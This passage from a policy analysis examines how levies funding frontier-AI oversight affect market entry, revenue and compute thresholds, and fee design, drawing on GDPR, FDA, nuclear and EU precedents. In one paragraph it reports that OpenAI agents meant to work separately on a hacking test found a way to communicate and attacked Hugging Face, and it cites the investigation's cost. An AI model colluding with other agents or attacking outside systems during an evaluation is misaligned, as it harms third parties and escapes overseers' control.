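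n + 1 = 16 ÷ √K.

If K is $16 million, three firms enter. A levy of F on each firm raises its fixed cost to K + F. The 16 cancels out when the two cases are compared, so in a market of any size the number of firms plus one is multiplied by

√(K ÷ (K + F)).

For a small levy, the percentage fall is only about half of F as a percentage of K, because the remaining firms sell more, and at wider margins, when a competitor stays away.

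If K is $5 billion and F is $25 million (an equal share of a $100 million levy among four developers), the fall is about 0.25 percent. In a market with room for about five firms, the levy reduces that number by 0.015. Because the actual number of firms must be whole, the levy would usually change nothing, but there is roughly a 1.5 percent chance that one fewer firm enters.

The right value of K depends on what the new company is trying to do. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research, and a competitor that learned from the results could avoid much of that cost. But the leaders now spend far more. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute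 in 2026, according to Epoch AI, though some of that presumably goes to running models for customers.

A company can meet the legal definition of a frontier developer for much less. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million.

The table shows how much the number of firms plus one would fall at each of these costs. Each of the three levies is what one developer would pay if four developers equally split an annual total of $10 million, $100 million or $1 billion.

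| Annual cost of competing (K) | Levy of $2.5 million | Levy of $25 million | Levy of $250 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140 million, one run at the legal threshold | 0.9% | 7.9% | 40% |
| $500 million, final training runs at OpenAI's 2024 scale | 0.25% | 2.4% | 18% |
| $5 billion, OpenAI's 2024 research compute | 0.025% | 0.25% | 2.4% |
| $50 billion, OpenAI's 2026 compute commitment | 0.0025% | 0.025% | 0.25% |

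A levy would have to equal about 23 percent of K to reduce the number of firms plus one by 10 percent. That is $1.2 billion for a company spending $5 billion a year, or 12 times what the whole industry would pay under a $100 million levy, but only $33 million for a company that trains one model just above the legal threshold. If the law had no revenue exemption, a fixed levy could therefore deter a specialist developer, such as one building a single large model for biology. It would be very unlikely to deter a company trying to match OpenAI.

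Changes in the size of the market matter far more than the levy. In the model, if K is $5 billion, a market that grows by 0.5 percent can support as many firms after a $25 million levy as it did before. According to Epoch AI, the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. That is equivalent to 7.5-fold growth a year, a pace at which revenue grows by 0.5 percent in less than a day.

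Rising costs, however, reduce the number of firms the market can support. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If K quadrupled and the market stayed the same size, the number of firms plus one would halve. Only five companies were at the frontier of computing power in late 2025, and the price of chips will probably affect whether a sixth joins them much more than any proposed levy would.

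The model treats every firm as identical, but a new developer usually pays more to raise money and has no customers yet. These disadvantages make entry harder with or without a levy, but they also mean some entrants are closer to giving up than the model implies.

### Duties that come with a levy

The laws that impose levies also impose duties, which could deter new developers more than the levies do. Faivre and Cen point out that even small firms can often meet a new tax obligation without hiring a compliance team, whereas AI-specific regulation may require one. A developer subject to audits needs staff to write safety plans, keep records and answer the auditor's questions, whatever its revenue.

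Delay could be the largest cost. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion above its running costs in the year before competitors overtake it. A review that delayed its release by one week would cost the developer about $19 million, or about three-quarters of the $25 million levy. Developers would face this cost only under a stricter law than New York's, or if they chose to wait for their auditors.

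Frontier AI laws are too new to show how the duties they impose affect competition. The closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits how companies collect and share personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement and other services. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 websites during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. One week after the law took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, particularly those owned by Google and Facebook, so market concentration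 rose by 17 percent.

Most of this effect was temporary. Johnson and colleagues report in their 2022 working paper that overall vendor use and concentration had returned to their earlier levels by the end of 2018. In advertising, however, vendor use was still 6 percent lower and concentration 6.3 percent higher. Weak enforcement may explain part of the recovery, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for years, and the researchers had no clean control group to show what would have happened without the law. They therefore put more weight on the sudden drop than on the recovery, because three quarters of the drop occurred within two days of the deadline.

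The concentration came from websites' choices. It rose whether or not a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that sites dropped small vendors because they expected large ones to offer better products or less legal risk. Business customers could likewise avoid small AI developers if they worried about using a model that broke a safety law. A levy wouldn't give them that worry, because customers aren't liable for what a developer owes the state.

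*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found much larger effects on mobile apps, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps arrived fell by 47 percent. The paper estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32 percent.

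The figure for exits is doubtful. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) pointed out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the same time, after announcing in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard. Apple's App Store, which the law also covered, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect, and had lost nearly as many before. The evidence on entry is stronger because the number of new apps fell by about half on Apple's store too. But entry began falling on both stores before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues attribute this early decline to developers anticipating the law, though a maturing app market could also explain it.

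Neither study measures the effect of a levy, because the GDPR imposes compliance costs rather than a fee for operating. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German app developers, 85 percent mentioned administrative burdens and 48 percent mentioned additional costs, including lawyers and data protection officers. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law also reduced revenue by restricting targeted advertising, and 38 percent of the developers who relied on ads reported a decline. A lump-sum levy raises a company's fixed costs, but it doesn't restrict what the company can sell or create uncertainty about how to obey the law.

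Apps are also far cheaper to develop than frontier models. If an app costs €10,000 to build and compliance adds €5,000, the formula above gives an 18 percent fall in the number of firms plus one. The same fall would require more than $2 billion in added costs for a frontier developer with a $5 billion budget.

One result from the app study does carry over to AI. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell almost as much as the total number of new apps. Developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the missing apps included many that would have become popular. AI developers may be equally hard to judge early on. According to Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's revenue was far below OpenAI's at the start of 2024 but had nearly caught up by 2026. A levy that deterred only the entrant that seemed least promising could therefore occasionally keep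 out a future leader, so even a 1.5 percent chance of losing a firm deserves some attention.

### How other regulators charge newcomers

Drug and nuclear regulators in the US collect much of their funding from the companies they regulate, and both charge some newcomers less.

A drug company must pay the FDA's $4.6 million application fee when it submits its application, often before it has sold anything. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists three grounds for a waiver: protecting public health, removing a significant barrier to innovation, and helping a small business submit its first application. FDA's *I own a small pharmaceutical business* defines a small business as one with fewer than 500 employees, including those of affiliates. Most drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the fee, no matter who makes them.

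Companies find it harder to get a waiver on innovation grounds. The FDA generally refuses one to companies that, together with their affiliates, have more than $20 million in working capital, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Almost any company able to train a frontier model would exceed that limit. The employee limit, on the other hand, could exempt developers with billions of dollars, because an AI developer can have only a few hundred staff. A regulator that wanted to copy these waivers would need to measure size by revenue or spending instead.

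The FDA also charges some small firms permanently lower rates. According to rates published by RAPS, large makers of generic drugs pay ten times the annual fee that small ones pay, and small businesses pay a quarter of the standard application fee for medical devices.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission must recover almost all of its budget from fees, except for some activities that Congress has excluded. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the agency's standard rate for reviewing applications at $337 per staff hour, but companies applying to build advanced reactors pay $154. A 10,000-hour review would cost such a company $1.54 million instead of $3.37 million. The agency also capped the total it can charge for certain reviews, so applicants know the most they could owe.

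The owner of a running reactor pays an annual fee, which in 2026 is $5,554,000 for each conventional reactor. For small modular reactors, eCFR's *§ 171.15 Annual fees* sets a sliding scale based on their combined heat output at a site. With the 2026 amounts, the fee would be $98,200 for a site of up to 20 megawatts, about $212,000 for 250 megawatts and about $2.5 million for 1,000 megawatts. Because the fee rises gradually, the owner of a slightly larger plant never owes much more.

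| Charge | Standard amount | Reduced amount | Who pays the reduced amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug application with clinical data, 2027 | $4,600,753 | None | Small businesses submitting their first application |
| Annual generic drug fee, 2027 | $1,927,291 | $192,729 | Small firms |
| Medical device application, 2027 | $636,732 | $159,183 | Small businesses |
| Nuclear review, per staff hour, 2026 | $337 | $154 | Advanced reactor applicants |
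| Annual reactor fee, 2026 | $5,554,000 | $98,200 | Small modular reactor sites up to 20 megawatts |

Someone else has to pay for these discounts. Congress excluded $19.4 million of support costs for advanced reactor reviews from the amount that the nuclear regulator must recover in 2026, so taxpayers pay them instead of existing reactor owners. New York's act doesn't give large AI developers similar relief from the cost of supervising exempt companies.

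The nuclear fee also shows that when firms split a fixed bill equally, a new entrant lowers each existing firm's share. The regulator split $527.6 million among 95 reactors in 2026, one more than the year before because the Palisades plant in Michigan had returned to service. If only 94 reactors had shared the same bill, each would have owed about $59,000 more. If four AI developers split a $100 million levy, the arrival of a fifth would reduce each one's payment from $25 million to $20 million. That saving is far too small to make an incumbent welcome a competitor, but the new firm would owe less than the incumbents did before it arrived.

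There is little evidence that the discounts bring in new companies. The nuclear regulator said its new rule reduces "financial hurdles for companies exploring entry into the nuclear sector," according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. This is plausible, but the fee is a small part of what a company pays for a reactor, which also includes design, construction and fuel. A levy would likewise be a small part of an AI developer's costs, which include chips.

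### Raising rivals' costs

A company may support regulation that costs it money if the regulation hurts its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman called this strategy "raising rivals' costs" in 1983. In the three-firm example, each developer earns $16 million before fixed costs. If a levy drove one out, the other two would each earn $28.4 million, so each would gain if its own levy was below $12.4 million.

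Several investors and officials have accused AI companies of using regulation to keep out competitors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, that some AI executives wanted regulation to protect them from startups and open-source competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear-mongering and blamed the company for state laws that he believed were damaging startups. Andreessen's argument could be right, though he also has a financial interest in it because his firm invests in startups.

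The argument works only if the charge reaches the competitors that incumbents want to exclude. New York's levy doesn't reach a startup with little revenue. In the FRONTIER Act, the most expensive duty, hiring a licensed verifier, would apply only to the largest developers. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, defends these tiers, saying they match scrutiny to risk. He notes that companies outside the frontier, which are most of the AI industry, would have no obligations under the bill. A charge limited to the largest firms raises their costs relative to everyone else's. In the earlier example of a per-token levy on one of three developers, each exempt rival gained $4.25 million.

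The reply is convincing for levies but less so for the duties. The federal bill would require a compliance audit from a developer with as little as $50 million in revenue if it had spent $1 billion on development over three years. A well-funded startup that has just released its first model could meet those conditions. The audit would cost very little compared with $1 billion, but the startup would be less prepared for it than an established developer, which would already have the staff and records.

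The levy design that large companies lobby for would be better evidence of their motives than their general support for regulation. A company trying to burden its smaller rivals would favor equal shares, a low exemption threshold and detailed paperwork. It would not ask for shares based on revenue, because it would then pay more than those rivals. A large developer might also support a levy because it wants the tests done, or because it prefers a predictable charge to a stricter law.

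### Buying evaluations separately or together

The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that under the leading proposals for private oversight, each developer would choose and pay its own verifier. A new developer would have to pay this fixed cost before it had much revenue. A pooled fund could reduce the cost by building each test only once and by charging small companies less.

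Suppose a set of safety tests costs $10 million to build and $1 million to run on one developer's models. If five developers each commissioned their own set, each would pay $11 million and the industry would pay $55 million. A pooled fund could build one set and run it five times for $15 million. Split equally, that would be $3 million per developer. If the fund charged in proportion to revenue, a new developer with 1 percent of the industry's revenue would owe $150,000. Verifiers working for several developers could also reuse their tests, but without much competition they wouldn't have to pass the savings on to customers.

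An investigation in the summer of 2026 provides a figure for one part of the cost. In July, OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skills, found a way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let three outside investigators working for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examine what had happened. The investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that they used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models to analyze more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts. OpenAI provided the credits for free, and METR took no payment.

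The $400,000 covers only the use of AI models, not the investigators' salaries or the time of the OpenAI staff who collected data for them. The incident was also unusually complicated, so a routine evaluation might cost much less. Even at $400,000 each, a hundred investigations a year would use $40 million in credits. If one developer with a $5 billion budget had to pay for all of them, its fixed costs in the entry model would rise by less than 1 percent.

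The credits probably cost OpenAI less than customers would pay for them. If running the model costs half what customers pay, OpenAI gave up about $200,000 in computing power, or less if the chips would have been idle. A new developer whose own model wasn't good enough to analyze the transcripts would have to buy the same work from a competitor at full price. A pooled fund could negotiate one discount for everyone. It could also pay for a model from a company that wasn't under investigation. That would address a problem raised in TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), which is that OpenAI supplied both the funding and the tool for an inquiry into itself.

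Pooling costs works less well for investigations than for building tests, because investigators can't reuse most of their work on one company's incident at another company. If the fund paid for investigations, careful developers would help pay to investigate the accidents of careless ones. The fund could avoid this by charging as the nuclear regulator does, billing by the hour for work on a particular company and dividing most of the remaining costs among all the companies it licenses. A startup that caused an incident would then pay for the inquiry alone but share the cost of developing tests with other developers.

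## Where do thresholds draw the line, and what do firms do near it?

New York charges a developer a share of the cost of overseeing its models only if the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million the previous year. Lawmakers use cutoffs like this to spare small companies, but a company just below the cutoff has a reason to stay there. The more it would owe as soon as it crossed, the stronger that reason is.

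### Compute tests and money tests

The US rules first set a threshold for the computing power a developer has used for training, then a financial threshold to identify the larger developers. The EU's AI Act uses only a compute threshold. The New York figures below come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the federal ones from the U.S. House of Representatives bill.

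| Rule | Training compute | Money test, including affiliates | What it triggers | Developers probably covered now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Levy and extra duties | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Same as New York | Extra duties, no levy | Same five |
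| FRONTIER Act, "large" | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Registration fee, yearly audit | Same five, perhaps a few startups |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | The same, plus a licensed verifier | Probably the same five |
| EU AI Act, presumed systemic risk | Above 10^25 | None | Extra duties, no levy | Same five, plus others such as Mistral |

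The 2025 version of New York's bill covered anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The 2026 amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. New York's assessment on developers has no counterpart in California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

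Under the federal bill, a developer's size is determined on the first day of every month, based on the previous three years. Revenue of $50 million over that period averages less than $17 million a year, so the spending test excludes far more companies than the revenue test. A developer has to meet both, so a startup that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would be neither "large" nor "very large", however capable its unreleased models were, and it would owe nothing in New York either.

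In the EU, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the European AI Office can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

### Who is covered, and for how long

The list of five is an estimate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, concluded that the New York and California thresholds would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

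That is almost certainly too few. Epoch AI can estimate a model's compute only when enough information is public, and Anthropic and Google disclose very little about their models. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million by the rough calculation in the previous section, a tiny fraction of the roughly $900 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing. By June 2025, Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models that it believed were above 10^25 operations. New York will soon provide better evidence, because large developers must register there by January 1, 2027, as EconoTimes reported, and the state must publish a list of those that do.

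A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run in about eighteen months would use ten times the compute of today's largest. Computing power also gets cheaper. If its price fell by 30 percent a year, a $140 million run would cost about $48 million after three years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 will exceed 10^25.

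The number of firms that owe a levy should grow much more slowly than the number of models above the compute threshold, because one developer often trains several models and the revenue test excludes many developers. But the compute test will exclude fewer and fewer developers. Eventually New York's rule could amount to a $500 million revenue test for any company that trains its own general-purpose models.

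Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier. Their median forecast is that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture a stable 14 to 16 new models a year. Under a levy with this threshold, a developer's liability would depend on the size of its rivals' training runs, which rivals keep secret.

Legislators can also change the thresholds. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says that "frontier developer" should mean developers that are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" should mean well-resourced ones. The department reviews these definitions each year, but only the legislature can amend them. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them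 by regulation, partly to account for inflation and cheaper computing. The Under Secretary could not lower them, so Congress would have to act if a better training method made dangerous models possible at 10^25 operations.

### The jump at $500 million

Economists call a threshold a notch when a firm's total liability jumps there, so that growing slightly can lower its profit. Suppose a levy raises $100 million a year and New York divides it equally among the developers above the threshold. Four developers already pay. A fifth developer, with $500 million in revenue, would owe $20 million if it crossed the threshold.

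Suppose also that the fifth developer keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. Growing from $500 million to $550 million earns it $10 million but adds $20 million to its levy. At $600 million the extra profit equals the extra levy, so the first $100 million of growth adds nothing to its profit after the levy. In general, the width of the unprofitable range is the jump in the levy divided by the profit on an extra dollar of sales.

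If New York instead divides the bill among developers in proportion to revenue, the jump nearly disappears. A $100 million levy is 0.1 percent of $100 billion in combined revenue, so a developer crossing the threshold owes about $500,000. It recovers that with about $2.5 million of extra sales.

| Total levy | Division | Cost of crossing $500 million | Revenue at which the developer breaks even |
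|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Equal, five payers | $2 million | $510 million |
| $10 million | By revenue | $50,000 | $500.25 million |
| $100 million | Equal, five payers | $20 million | $600 million |
| $100 million | By revenue | $500,000 | $502.5 million |
| $1 billion | Equal, five payers | $200 million | $1.5 billion |
| $1 billion | By revenue | $5 million | $526 million |

The results depend on the profit from extra sales, which can be much higher than a company's overall profit margin. A developer that loses money after paying for research might still keep 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales. For that developer, a $20 million jump makes only the first $40 million of extra sales unprofitable.

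Growth also weakens the incentive. A developer whose revenue doubles from $300 million to $600 million in a year passes the whole range in the table's third row, and staying below the threshold would mean giving up much larger profits later. Delaying revenue is a more realistic response. New York's threshold applies to revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a developer heading for $510 million could start a large contract in January instead of November, finish the year at $499 million and put off the levy for a year. It might well do this with $20 million at stake, but $500,000 would hardly justify the legal work of renegotiating the contract.

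So the meaning of "pro rata" makes a large difference to what a developer near the threshold pays, and New York's act doesn't say what the shares should be proportional to. The words ordinarily mean "in proportion", which suggests a proportion to something, and equal shares would be an odd reading if the legislature had size in mind. The department's practice also points toward revenue, since it divides costs among New York insurers in proportion to the premiums they write in the state, under section 206 of the Financial Services Law. Revenue is therefore the more likely choice, but the act would probably also allow equal shares, since nothing in the text excludes them and section 1429 gives the office broad power to write rules.

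The office could remove the notch by charging only for revenue above $500 million. A developer with $501 million would then owe about $1,000 of a $100 million levy. The amounts owed by the other developers would change little. Exempting the first $500 million of revenue for each of five developers removes $2.5 billion from a $100 billion base, which raises the rate from 0.1 percent to 0.103 percent. The sliding scale for small nuclear reactors in the previous section follows the same principle.

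### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known evidence on notches comes from France, where many labor laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including requirements to set up a works council and follow stricter procedures for large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). They found an unusual cluster of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50.

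The cost estimate comes from a model in which better-managed firms normally grow larger, and it compares the economy with and without the rules. The loss was 1.3 percent of GDP if wages were fully flexible and 3.4 percent if they were only partly flexible, as in France. Workers lost the most, because firms that stop at 49 employees hire fewer people, which pushes down wages or creates unemployment. Small firms gained because they paid less for labor and faced smaller competitors. The theory of a levy with exempt rivals predicts the same division of gains and losses, though here the exempt firms include some that would have grown.

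*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) examines innovation around the same threshold. The share of firms that innovate falls sharply just below 50 employees. Firms in that range also respond less when demand for their products rises, presumably because a successful invention would require them to hire past the threshold. The rules reduce innovation across the French economy by an estimated 5.4 percent, and nearly all of the loss is in incremental improvements. A firm with a major breakthrough expects to grow far beyond 50 employees, so it has little reason to stay below the threshold.

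Some firms in the cluster may be under-reporting their workforce rather than staying small. The policy note *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) concludes that many do. If firms mainly misreport their size, some escape the rules, but the economy loses less output than Garicano and colleagues' model implies.

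The French results probably overstate the effect on AI developers. France has thousands of firms near 50 employees, many of which grow slowly and can remain at 49 for years. All five developers in the table are far above $500 million, and a company that trains a frontier model is nearly always trying to become very large, like the French firms with breakthroughs. The companies most likely to stay just below the threshold are specialists with stable sales, such as a developer of a general-purpose model for law firms that expects to earn $480 million a year for the foreseeable future.

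Like the French threshold, the AI thresholds trigger many obligations at once. A developer that crosses New York's line also has to publish a safety framework, follow it and send quarterly risk summaries. Those duties could easily cost more than its share of funding a $10 million office. A developer that stays small may therefore be doing so to avoid the duties, and in that case removing only the notch in the levy wouldn't change its decision.

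### Staying below an AI threshold

A developer could not escape New York's act simply by splitting into two subsidiaries that each train half a model. The act adds together the revenue of all companies under common control, direct or indirect, and its definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert".

The federal bill's definition of an affiliate seems to contain a mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns a developer directly. A court might well ignore the gap, since the bill's purpose is clear, but the sponsors could close it by adding "directly or indirectly", as New York does.

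Independent companies remain separate under both. An investor without control is not an affiliate, so its revenue doesn't count toward a startup's. A developer could also sell its consumer business to outside investors and collect a license fee. If the business had $900 million in sales and paid the developer $400 million, the developer would fall below New York's line, assuming it had no other revenue. But giving up control of its main product to save $500,000, or even $20 million, would be a very bad trade.

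Changing how sales are recorded is a cheaper way to stay below the threshold, because neither text defines gross revenue. A developer with $600 million of sales through cloud providers could fall below New York's threshold by recording only the $480 million left after the providers take their 20 percent share. Auditors limit this choice, but companies can rewrite their contracts to get the accounting treatment they want. New York could remove the incentive with a rule that counts the full amount customers pay.

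Compute is harder to check. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list several questions that a compute threshold leaves open. Developers often train a model on text generated by another model, and it isn't obvious whether the computing power used to generate that text counts. Training runs also fail partway and restart from a saved copy, which may repeat a stage of training, and it isn't obvious whether the repeated computing counts. If models someday keep learning while customers use them, even running a model could count as training it.

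These choices can decide whether a model is covered. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate the training text. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 if generating the text counts, which is above the threshold, and 0.8 × 10^26 if it doesn't. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that states would make different choices, so that the same model would be covered in one state and exempt in another. They also expect developers to exploit the ambiguity and regulators to respond by auditing training runs, at a cost to both.

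New York and the federal bill both count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (a method that rewards a model for good answers) toward the total. When Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, observers estimated that training after the initial run took 10 to 20 percent of a model's compute. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations in the initial run and 15 percent of its total compute afterward would end up at about 1.06 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

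A developer planning a training run just above 10^26 operations could stay below the threshold while losing little performance, since a model trained with 1 percent less compute is almost as good. But a developer planning a run at 20 times the threshold would have to cut its compute by 95 percent. A developer that has already trained a frontier model also can't escape New York's definition by training smaller models later, because the definition covers anyone who "has trained" one, with no time limit.

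Fine-tuning another firm's model may be the easiest way to sell a frontier product without becoming a frontier developer. Suppose a company takes a model that another firm trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 of its own. In New York, the result is a frontier model because the total includes the original run. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and this company has used only a hundredth of the threshold amount. On the most natural reading, it owes nothing, even with billions in revenue. The federal bill has no similar wording about the developer's own compute use, so how it would treat this company is less certain. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company as the provider of a modified model if its changes use more than a third of the original compute.

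This gap is reasonable if the original developer has already paid for testing, but less so if that developer was exempt or fine-tuning adds dangerous abilities. An earlier version of New York's bill partly addressed the gap with a second category for distilled models (those trained on a larger model's output) whose compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS suggests that legislators dropped this category because developers could build small, powerful models by other methods.

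A developer could try to avoid the levy by not registering. As Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's penalties, it would then owe the unpaid assessment plus $365,000 a year, which is a small addition to a $20 million share. But it would also be operating illegally, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first failure to file a required document and up to $3 million for each later one. Rivals also have a reason to report it, because their own shares would fall if it paid.

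### Spending as the trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead of the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They mention counting only spending on computing power as an alternative.

One reason to base a threshold on spending is that training compute is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which performed better when given more computing power to reason about each question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Some risks, such as a spy stealing a valuable training method, also have nothing to do with a particular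 model. A company that spends billions on AI is likely to create these risks however much compute its latest model used. The list of such companies also changes more slowly than the list of leading models and is easier for legislators to follow.

A levy triggered by spending has a further advantage over one triggered by revenue, because it reaches a company that builds powerful models for years before selling anything. The sample wording would cover the startup with $5 billion of spending and no sales, which escapes both New York's levy and the federal bill's upper tiers. But the startup would have to pay from its investors' money. If the levy were split equally and each share were $20 million, a company with a $1 billion budget would owe 2 percent of it. The company could afford that but might prefer to avoid the levy by spending $999 million.

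Unlike a revenue notch, which discourages sales, a spending notch therefore discourages research, and it can also discourage safety work. The federal bill counts security and evaluation as AI spending, so a developer that had spent $990 million over three years could enter the "large" tier by hiring a large team of testers. The sponsors could remove this incentive by excluding security and evaluation from the total, but some developers would then relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

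When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill targeted, or more so. A spending threshold could miss those models too. But lawmakers can set separate thresholds for reporting and payment, much as New York already does. They can require reports from any developer whose models might be dangerous and collect money only from those that can easily pay. Mistakes in the payment threshold matter much less, because a wrongly exempted company is still supervised and the others cover its share.

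I would therefore judge a levy's threshold mainly by how easily officials can measure it and how small a jump in the charge it creates. A revenue threshold does well on both if the levy applies only to revenue above it.

### Few payers and loss-making payers

New York divides the full cost of its office among the liable developers, however few there are. If CSIS's shorter list were right and the office cost $10 million, OpenAI and xAI would each pay $5 million under an equal split, instead of the $2 million each would pay if five developers were liable. The act doesn't cap a developer's share or specify who pays if no developer qualifies.

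Dividing the bill by revenue doesn't solve this problem. If Anthropic and OpenAI alone split the bill according to the AI revenue figures used earlier, Anthropic would supply about 77 percent of the budget of an office that oversees it. The office can legally recover its costs even if Anthropic dislikes its decisions, so it has more protection than an auditor on a contract. But if Anthropic stopped operating in New York, OpenAI's bill would more than quadruple.

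The EU has already run a levy on a small group of companies, some of them unprofitable. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission supervises online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges their owners for the cost. It divides its estimated costs in proportion to each service's users, then caps each company's fee at 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income (profit after all expenses) in the previous financial year. A company that made a loss pays nothing, and the companies still below their caps make up the shortfall.

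Suppose supervision costs €45 million, about what the Commission set out to collect in the first year, and three platforms have 200 million, 100 million and 150 million users. Their initial shares are €20 million, €10 million and €15 million. The third made a loss, so its €15 million moves to the other two, raising their bills to €30 million and €15 million. If the first earned €50 billion, its cap is €25 million, which leaves €5 million of its bill to be moved. If the second earned €30 billion, it is at its cap of €15 million, so no platform can be charged the remaining €5 million and the EU's general budget has to cover it.

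Meta complained that loss-making companies paid nothing, even if they had many users or needed more supervision, and that others therefore paid a disproportionate amount. Meta and TikTok both challenged their 2023 fees in court. Meta objected to the use of its whole group's income, and TikTok argued that the Commission could count someone who used both a phone and a laptop twice.

On September 10, 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set the two companies' fees. The Commission had set out its method for counting users in those decisions, and the court held that it should have used a delegated act, a more formal type of regulation. The court temporarily left the fees in effect and gave the Commission up to twelve months after the judgment became final to correct the problem. The Commission responded that the correction was purely formal and that it would adopt a delegated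 act and then new fee decisions.

New York's office could face a similar challenge if it announced its formula only on developers' invoices. State law differs from EU law, but a formula adopted by regulation after public comment would be easier to defend, particularly when the statute doesn't specify a measure.

A profit-based cap would work badly in a levy on AI developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made losses recently. If they and xAI reported losses for the year, all three would owe nothing, even though they do little besides frontier AI. Google's parent, Alphabet, earned roughly $130 billion in 2025 and Meta roughly $60 billion, so their caps would be about $65 million and $30 million. Together they could pay $95 million of a $100 million levy for testing frontier AI, mostly out of advertising profits.

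Becoming profitable would change this only slightly. If Anthropic made a profit of $10 billion in a year, its cap would be $5 million, less than a hundredth of a percent of its revenue at the October 2026 rate. A developer can also reduce its profit by spending more on research, so a cap based on profit would favor those that spend the most on training.

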